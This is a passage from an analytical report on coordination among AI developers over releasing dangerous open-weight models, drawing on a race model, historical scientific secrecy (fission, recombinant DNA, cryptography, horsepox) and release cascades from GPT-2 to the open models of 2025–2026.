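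A developer's accounts would help to distinguish the two games, mainly by indicating how much it would lose if it offered a dangerous model only through hosted access. A large cloud company such as Amazon might lose little, while a start-up without enough chips to serve its users might lose a lot. The reported tripling of Moonshot's revenue doesn't settle this, because customers may simply have wanted a better model.

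A signed promise would be weak evidence, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to sign. What developers did after signing would be stronger evidence. If they broke the promise even with proof that everyone else was keeping it, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If they broke it only when they doubted the others, that would suggest an assurance game. Some developers may also be in one position and some in the other.

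### The arithmetic of partial restraint

Suppose several developers agree to withhold a dangerous model and keep their word, but n others stay outside the agreement. If each of the others has an independent 30% chance of releasing such a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Holdouts | Chance of at least one release in a year | Reduction if one more joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
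| 6 | 88% | 5 points |
| 5 | 83% | 7 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 0 | 0% | – |

Each new member adds more protection than the one before. The first of the six to join lowers the risk by only 5 points, while the sixth lowers it by 30. This gives developers a reason to wait, because an early member gives up the gains from publishing for only a small reduction in risk. An agreement can avoid this by taking effect only when enough developers have joined.

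The longer a partial agreement has to last, the more likely it is that a developer outside it will release the weights. A single holdout has a 66% chance of releasing within three years, the same as the chance that at least one of three holdouts releases within one year.

The 30% figure is only an illustration, and a holdout's chance of releasing may change as others join. The last holdout would have the market for open models of that ability to itself. If this raised its chance of releasing from 30% to 50%, persuading the second-to-last holdout to join would lower the overall risk only from 51% to 50%. But a lone holdout would also face all the blame and political pressure, which might make it more careful.

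The risk of release also depends on which developer joins. If one holdout has a 50% chance of releasing and two others have 10% each, the chance that at least one releases is about 60%. Persuading one of the cautious developers to join lowers this to 55%, but persuading the reckless one lowers it to 19%. But the developer most likely to release probably has the most to gain by staying out.

Even an agreement that every developer joins gives complete protection only if nobody breaks it. If each of eleven members had an independent 2% chance of breaking it in a year, the chance of at least one release would be about 20%.

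### How release differs from a race

Competition can also make developers careless before they decide whether to publish. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

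By lowering s slightly, a team improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it does win. The teams keep cutting safety until these two effects balance. If no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, the chance of disaster is:

P(disaster) = 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en

The number of teams is n, and μ is the highest capability a team can have. A larger μ makes skill matter more relative to risk-taking. When μ = 1 and the enmity e = 1, meaning that teams regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

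Some of this applies to open releases. A developer that wants the attention that comes with publishing first may shorten its safety tests, and national rivalry gives it another reason to hurry. The danger also grows with the number of competitors, as it does in the holdout calculation.

But only the winner's safety matters in the race, so a careless team that finishes last does no harm. With open weights, a careless developer can still do harm by publishing a dangerous model long after the leaders have reached the same level.

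In the race model, taking safety precautions also slows a team down. A developer that withholds its weights, however, can keep training at full pace and sell hosted access. It may even keep its lead longer, because competitors can't study the weights, but it gives up the adoption and publicity that an open release would bring. The payoffs also differ, because a disaster in the race leaves every team with nothing, whereas a company that publishes a harmful model may keep its profits. The race model therefore probably understates the temptation to publish.

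Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% for two teams, and from 80% to 83% for five, if every team knows how capable the others are, because a leader with a close rival has a reason to take risks. In an assurance game, developers need to know whether the others will withhold. An agreement that let them verify this without revealing how close each was to the next level of ability would not add to the pressure to race.

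## When scientists tried to keep dangerous results secret

Scientists had to decide whether to withhold dangerous results long before AI developers did. Nuclear physicists failed to agree on secrecy in 1939 but succeeded in 1940. Biologists, cryptographers and virologists later faced similar choices. In each case, any group that had the result could publish it, just as any capable AI developer can publish its weights. These cases therefore give some evidence about when restraint holds.

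### Uranium fission: the failure of 1939

At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each fission released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei. The resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb. Physicists therefore wanted to know how many neutrons, if any, each fission released.

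Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York to escape the coming war, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard's early proposal that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play it down, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

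On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's account, Szilard wrote only that steps to prevent publication might be necessary, and that he would cable if his colleagues agreed on any. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, therefore had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first if they waited. No cable came, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

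By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to withhold the results. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay the papers. His decision was close to the moral deference that Bostrom and colleagues later recommended.

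The French paper almost ended this arrangement at once, because Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also argued that continued silence would put pressure on Joliot, since the Americans could read French results without revealing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, a respected physicist who oversaw the Columbia group.

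While Pegram deliberated, Szilard and his friends tried to build a wider agreement. The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to go along, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. A group in Washington that had also observed neutrons promised to withhold future papers. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

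The French refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter already in print. Weart, who used the participants' papers and interviews, found several other reasons:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- The group thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They were right about the design physicists then had in mind, which would have used tons of natural uranium.
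- They needed to publish first to attract money for research on nuclear power.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew had only two refugees behind it.
- They expected copies of the private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

The last point had some force. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, describes the prospect of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. The French doubts about the pact were also reasonable, given how many laboratories had to cooperate.

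But the French also mistakenly believed, based on an American news service report, that the Washington group had already seen the neutrons that Joliot's group found. In fact, the Washington physicists had seen neutrons that emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this in a cable, and Joliot replied that his opinion was to publish now.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government. In Germany, physicists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Pegram had already concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group had released its papers for printing.

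Each explanation in the previous sections only partly explains Joliot's decision. He judged the danger to be smaller than Szilard did, as in the unilateralist's curse, but he also expected to gain from publishing and doubted that others would hold back. Addressing only one of these factors might not have changed his mind.

### How secrecy held in 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilard withheld one of his own papers, which concluded that a reactor would probably work, and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists extra if they gave up publications, because they had not yet made their names. A government committee on uranium did almost nothing about secrecy. At its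 meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

One of the results they withheld was Anderson and Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but Pegram sided with Szilard this time. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

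Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for fission, later named plutonium. But on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection between their work and fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

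Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, chaired a subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council, an American scientific body. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send his group any paper related to fission before printing it. The group reviewed papers by mail, released the harmless ones, and sent the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing all sensitive work on fission, without any government involvement.

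The war explains much of this success. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan. The war had also reduced the number of people who had to cooperate. Britain had already imposed secrecy, Germany was defeating France, and Joliot's main collaborators soon escaped to England, so Breit needed the cooperation of American editors and physicists, whereas Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory in four countries. Breit's committee could also stop a paper whose authors did not know it was dangerous, which a promise from them could not have done.

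Secrecy protected particular results better than it concealed the existence of a weapons project. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split without being struck by a neutron, looked through Western journals in early 1942 and found that papers on fission had disappeared. He inferred from their absence alone that the Americans and British were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. His letter was one of several warnings, as Soviet spies had already sent reports of British bomb research.

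The physicists also couldn't keep the underlying science secret for long. In the autumn of 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish the details, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that held

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

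In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. No one is known to have broken the pause in the seven months between the letter and the meeting.

Berg and his colleagues asked biologists to delay a few experiments for some months while other work with the technique could continue, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to withhold finished discoveries indefinitely. The people asking also had more to lose, since they included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method and would have been among the first to benefit from using it freely. In 1939, the French had received the proposal from Szilard, a refugee with no permanent position, while Fermi seemed to be competing with them.

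Biologists also depended heavily on public money. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the American research, issued rules for recombinant DNA experiments in 1976. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, describes this as the point when biologists lost their freedom from government controls. A laboratory that ignored the 1974 pause could already expect trouble from the colleagues who reviewed its papers and grant applications. The biotechnology industry was only beginning, so few companies had a financial reason to go ahead.

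The pause is a better precedent for postponing the training of a dangerous model than for withholding one that already exists, because no biologist had a finished result that a single leak could have made available to everyone.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the study of codes, was largely a government monopoly in the United States until the mid-1970s. Then university researchers published methods that let people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, feared that other countries would adopt codes it could not break. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, first sought a law restricting publication, but the proposal was "dead on arrival", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Martin Hellman,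 one of the Stanford researchers, thought a law would fail anyway, because scientists would give 100 talks about a paper before submitting it.

In 1981, a group of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer proposed voluntary review instead. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the procedure. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who objected could go to a five-member panel, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply.

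George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was the group's only dissenter. The government had placed a secrecy order on an encryption device he invented, threatening him with two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked, but withdrew the order in 1978. Davida argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge directly applicable to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one. He also questioned the scheme's legality and thought the public would gain far more from open research than the NSA would lose. Landau quotes his advice that the agency should "perform its mission in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

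By 1982, according to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme and found a problem in only two, which it resolved with the authors. Landau puts the number at 35 and says the NSA suggested minor changes to two. At the time, the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year.

Sources disagree about how long the procedure lasted. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. But Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Perhaps it remained formally in effect after most researchers had stopped using it.

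Even in the review's early years, the NSA hardly ever asked researchers to give up something important, so the review did not show that they would. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The review had also started late. After *Scientific American* described one of the new methods in 1977, the method's inventors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received 7,000 requests for their report.

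In 1989, one person easily defeated informal pressure to withhold a paper. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had designed new encryption functions, but Xerox refused to let him submit the paper describing them to a journal. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, the programmer John Gilmore (1989) wrote that he had heard the NSA, a large customer of Xerox, had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Gilmore sold nothing to the NSA, so it could not pressure him in the same way. He had a copy of the paper that Xerox had distributed earlier without conditions, and he posted it online and offered printed copies for $10.

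American review did not cover researchers abroad either. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* describes how three Israeli computer scientists found a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret information and publicised it at conferences.

Openness probably did less harm than the NSA had feared. Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign users adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected. He had also come to share Hellman's concern about poorly protected commercial computers. He said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available. If the review had stopped the main discoveries, it might have done more damage than it prevented.

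### Horsepox

In 2016, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta assembled the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease eradicated by 1980. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work. One of its executives, Seth Lederman, hoped horsepox could provide a safer smallpox vaccine, according to Michigan Public (2018). Two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported.

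Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, objected that the horsepox synthesis paper made smallpox technically easier to recreate and that its benefits did not justify the risk. Gregory Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and that the business case was even weaker.

Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied that skilled scientists could already work out the method from published research, and that others would still find it difficult. They had told the World Health Organization about their interest in the work, obtained their university's approval, and had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper. They thought governments should control dangerous viruses rather than the technology used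 to make them, since attempts to stop technology had always failed. Both sides agreed that the method could apply to smallpox, but they disagreed about the paper's marginal risk, or how much it added to what was already available.

In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist out of 100 goes ahead with research that ought to be left alone. If each of the 100 independently had a 1% chance of wrongly proceeding, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

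The curse probably explains part of what happened. Evans's team sincerely expected benefits that other experts doubted, and their decision settled the matter for everybody. But the model assumes that others had considered the same step and decided against it, and other laboratories may have had no interest in horsepox or no money to make it. Tonix also had a commercial reason to proceed, and Noyce and Evans mention that synthesising the virus gave them commercial freedom to use it. The case also fits the model less well because the researchers did consult others, including Canadian agencies, though mainly in one country.

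Objecting after the work is complete can make matters worse. *PLOS ONE* had published the method, but Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, blames media coverage for spelling out what the method could be used for. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recommend deciding about publication before the research begins, partly because malicious people can learn from public criticism which approaches experts consider dangerous. They also note that funders increasingly require researchers to share data and that universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished papers.

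Despite the controversy, Tonix announced in January 2020 that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) remarked in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to notice.

### Why some attempts held and others failed

The table compares the four cases. It treats the fission attempts of 1939 and 1940 together where their circumstances were similar.

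| | Fission, 1939–40 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Cryptography, from 1981 | Horsepox, 2016–18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable groups | Two for the key experiment in early 1939, more by 1940 | Many university laboratories | A few dozen American researchers at first, many more later | Unknown, but few had the skills |
| Shared employer or funder | None | Public agencies funded much of the work | Partly, through federal grants | None; a private company paid |
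| Access to journals | Open in 1939; editors cooperated in 1940 | Journals published the call to pause | Journals left the decision to authors | Two refused, a third accepted |
| Cost of waiting | Possible loss of credit and funding | A few months' delay to some experiments | Usually a short review | Delay to a possible vaccine |
| Gain from defecting | Credit and money for nuclear power research | Scientific credit, at the risk of censure | Credit, wider use of the method | A published paper and a possible product |
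| Result | Failed in 1939, held in 1940 | Held | Held at first, then lost importance | No agreement to withhold |

Having only a few groups involved did not guarantee agreement. In March 1939, only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the key experiment, and they still failed to agree. Many more biologists were involved in the pause in their field, and they kept to it. They had common funders and a request from the leaders of their field, and they gave up little by waiting.

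Journals were most useful for keeping dangerous results secret when nearly all authors depended on them and the editors worked together. A refusal by one editor achieves little if another will accept the paper, as happened with horsepox, or if someone can release it without a journal, as Gilmore did.

### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers resemble the physicists of 1939 more than the biologists of 1974. The eleven companies in the earlier table are in three countries and have no common employer or funder. A government might threaten to stop buying from a developer that publishes a dangerous model, as the NSA reportedly did with Xerox, but the threat would not influence a developer that sells the government nothing. AI also has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*, since a developer can publish weights on its own website without asking an editor.

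On the other hand, weights are much easier to withhold than a scientific result. A physicist could have revealed the carbon measurement in a single number, and a cryptographer could explain a new method in a talk. Nobody can pass on a trillion weights in conversation, and a rival that learns of a model's existence still has to train its own. But developers usually advertise the abilities of models they withhold, so outsiders can learn of them without detective work like Flerov's. Rivals then know that such a model is possible and may be more willing to pay to build one.

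AI developers can also get credit without a full release more easily than physicists could. Weisskopf and Breit both tried to protect authors' claims to a discovery while delaying publication. An AI developer can publish test results and sell hosted access while keeping its weights private. OpenAI published its results on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, months before it released the full weights. This option helps less if a company releases weights because it lacks the chips to serve its own users.

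How much people give up by waiting depends on how long they must wait. Berg's pause ended with a meeting, and Breit promised eventual publication. A developer that withholds a model until defenders have fixed certain software flaws could make a similar promise. But a model that would help someone make a pathogen may remain dangerous for many years, and its developer would have to give up the benefits of an open release for all that time.

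Szilard's argument that silence gives an advantage applies well to AI. A closed developer can download and study its rivals' open models, but they cannot inspect its weights. Joliot, who needed publications to raise money, did not accept the argument, and a start-up that needs users and investors may not accept it either.

AI developers can also repeat the factual mistakes of 1939 and 1940. Joliot's group thought the Americans had already revealed the important result, but the Americans had published something less useful. A developer might release a model because it believes a comparable one is already public, when its test missed a dangerous difference between the two. McMillan and Abelson did not realise what their result could contribute to, and a developer may not discover a dangerous ability that it never tested for.

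Breit's committee could catch such mistakes because other experts read each paper before it was published. Outside experts could similarly test AI models before release. But Breit needed to persuade only the editors of American journals, whereas these testers would need access to unreleased models from competing companies in the United States, China and France.

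## How one release leads to others

The calculation about holdouts assumed that each developer decides independently, but a developer may publish partly because another has done so. A series of releases linked in this way is a release cascade. If cascades are common, preventing one release could prevent several. But if the other developers would have published anyway, because training had become cheap enough for them, preventing the first release only gains time.

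### How a release changes rivals' decisions

Releasing one model's weights can remove the commercial value of keeping similar models secret. Once people can download a comparable model, a closed developer would lose less income by publishing its own, and the attention it gained might be worth more than the lost sales. This applies most when the closed model is no better than the free one.

A release also lets others train the published weights further, copy the model's design or reuse its code. An organisation that could never have trained such a model from scratch may then have a model of its own to publish, so the number of capable developers grows.

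Third, one release gives other developers a justification for their own. They can argue that a second model of the same kind adds little risk, and this is often true. In the earlier example of a release worth −1, a private gain of 0.5 led each developer to publish 31% of the time. If one of the five has published and a second release would do a tenth of the harm, the second release is worth −0.1. Each of the other four then publishes 66% of the time, assuming developers still misjudge by the same amount. The chance that at least one of those four publishes rises from 77% to 99%.

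Falling costs can produce the same sequence even if developers don't influence each other. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in January 2026 that the cost of matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, from $43,000 for the original training to $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). On average, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a company with $10 million could match a $100 million model after two and a half years, although the rate may differ for much larger models.

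The two explanations overlap because costs fall partly through what people publish. Karpathy, for example, took many of his improvements from another open project. Dates can still help to separate the explanations. Planning and training a large model takes many months, so a rival's release a few weeks earlier can't be the reason the model exists. It could be the reason the company published the model, because a company can make that decision much faster.

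### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company worried people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce it, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss the risks. It planned to release larger versions in stages as it learned how people used the smaller ones. Other researchers twice published something larger than OpenAI had.

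| Date in 2019 | Publisher | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | OpenAI | 117 million |
| May | OpenAI | 345 million |
| June | Connor Leahy | Slightly more than 345 million |
| August | OpenAI | 774 million |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen | 1.5 billion (replica) |
| 5 November | OpenAI | 1.5 billion (original) |

Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had also trained a replica of the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimated that it took him about 200 hours and cost only 600 to 800 euros because Google had given him most of the computing power for free. He said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

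Leahy thought OpenAI was wrong about the danger, and an hour's conversation with three of its researchers didn't persuade him to withhold his model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then convinced him that the decision mattered beyond GPT-2, because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy kept most of his original opinions but withheld the model, broadly in line with the principle of conformity.

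He turned out to have given up little by withholding the weights. In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), he reported that the replica was far weaker than the original. On one standard test its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had published. But he thought others could save computing power by starting from his weights, so publishing them might still have brought a full replica closer.

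In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size version. It called coordination difficult but possible. One difficulty was that it often didn't know whom to contact in another organisation about unreleased work.

Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a full-size replica later that month. Google again provided the computing time, valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no previous experience with language models, but they could adapt the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. On most tests, the replica predicted text about as well as the original.

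They justified the release partly by saying that their work was "not unique", since many others could do the same. They also argued that large language models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. Before publishing, they had tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions, without success. OpenAI had talked with Leahy but missed the chance to talk with them, though a conversation might not have changed their minds.

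OpenAI published the original in November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported. The replica probably didn't cause this, because OpenAI had announced in August, before Gokaslan and Cohen published it, that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' research or signs of misuse changed its mind. In November, OpenAI said it had kept to this plan although others had released larger models in the meantime. It had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the version already public.

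The prospect of replicas did influence OpenAI, however. When it published the 345-million-parameter version in May, one of the considerations it listed was how soon others were likely to reproduce and publish the models. A developer can therefore respond to a release it expects from a rival, even if that release never happens.

Developers also followed each other in withholding models. The Grover team and Hugging Face both held back their largest models in 2019. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and pointed out that its size matched the published versions of Grover and GPT-2. Moonshot applied a similar standard to Kimi K3.1 Pro seven years later.

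OpenAI may have acted too early in withholding GPT-2. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, one of the researchers behind the decision, comparing the situation with financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right.

### DeepSeek R1 and its followers, 2025

DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025. Its hosted service charged less than a twentieth of the price of o1, OpenAI's comparable model. Eleven days later, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

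OpenAI announced in March that it would publish an open-weight language model, its first since GPT-2. It delayed the release for more safety tests, then published the gpt-oss models on 5 August. Altman told CNBC that month that without such a release, the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. "That was a factor in our decision, for sure," he said, though not the only one.

This is good evidence that Chinese releases influenced OpenAI, since Altman had little to gain by admitting it. Cheaper training alone doesn't explain the change. Meta had published capable Llama models since 2023, including one in July 2024 that came close to OpenAI's best, and OpenAI had not released weights in response. But R1 was only one of several strong Chinese models by August, and OpenAI might have reached the same decision without it.

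The link between R1 and Baidu's change of policy is more direct. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. In February 2025, less than four weeks after R1 came out, Baidu announced that it would publish its next main model, Ernie 4.5, and it did so on 30 June. Li told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much publishing its best models could help adoption. Baidu was already developing Ernie 4.5, so R1 had more influence on the decision to publish the model than on its development.

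DeepSeek also gave other developers a design to build on. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. Moonshot still had to train its own weights, but DeepSeek had already shown that the design worked at a large scale. DeepSeek, which had itself benefited from falling costs, put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That figure suggested to other companies that they could afford to compete.

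### Kimi K3 and the Western releases of 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model at the time. A White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Meta, Mistral and Amazon published large models within five months of K3, but the evidence that they were responding to it differs by company.

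Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October by publishing the weights of an existing model, as the headline of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. K3 can't have been necessary for the model to exist, but it came early enough to influence Meta's decision to open it. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wanted the centre of open development to be in the United States, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). But Meta had published models for years, including the much smaller Glimmer in August, so it didn't need a Chinese example to do so again.

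Mistral opened hosted access to Large 4 on 6 October. It had trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026). Training could therefore have begun just after K3 came out, but Mistral must have planned it and obtained the chips earlier. If renting one such chip cost $4 an hour, two months on 4,000 of them would cost about $23 million, which many companies could afford. That figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

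Mistral would probably have published Large 4 even if K3 had never existed, though perhaps in a smaller size or at a later date. It has published weights since its first model in 2023, and its previous large model was also open. News coverage nonetheless presented the launch as a reply to China, for example Stanciuc (2026), *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*.

Mistral waited about three weeks before publishing the weights of Large 4, so that developers, security specialists and government authorities could test the model. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 took almost nine months, and Moonshot waited about twelve days with K3.1 Pro. Competition may have shortened these periods, but the companies also waited for different reasons. Mistral used the time partly for further training, which improved the model's scores in programming and cyber defence, according to Stanciuc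 (2026) in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Amazon began work on Ergo well before K3. The company spent 11 months building the infrastructure to train it, according to *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (Paul, 2026). Ergo came out on 1 December, so this work must have started by January. Amazon also estimated that its base model was 19.6 times as efficient on code as Kimi K2's, which was less than a year and a half old. Such gains help explain why several companies could produce models of this kind at about the same time.

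Amazon's decision to publish Ergo is easier to connect with Chinese releases. Amazon had kept the weights of its earlier Nova models private. It pitched Ergo to businesses that wanted an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Chinese developers had shown that such customers would use open weights, and possible American restrictions on Chinese AI companies gave those customers a reason to switch. A government that restricts foreign open models may therefore encourage domestic companies to publish their own. Amazon also had other motives, since it had gone a year without a new Nova model and customers had begun asking awkward questions.

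American developers now also compete to publish the best American open model. In October, Meta claimed that Muse Spark Open was the best. Less than seven weeks later, Amazon reported that Ergo beat every other American open model on all seven of its coding tests. On one of them, DeepSWE, Ergo scored 74.2% and Muse Spark Open scored 56.6%. This competition rewards each developer for publishing a more capable model than the last one released.

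So far, the American companies have mostly been catching up. In Amazon's own comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of nine public tests, although Ergo did better on all three of Amazon's private ones. This kind of cascade adds to the number of strong open models but does little to raise the highest level of ability. It would be more dangerous if a developer responded to others' releases by publishing a much more capable model.

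### Developers that kept their best models closed

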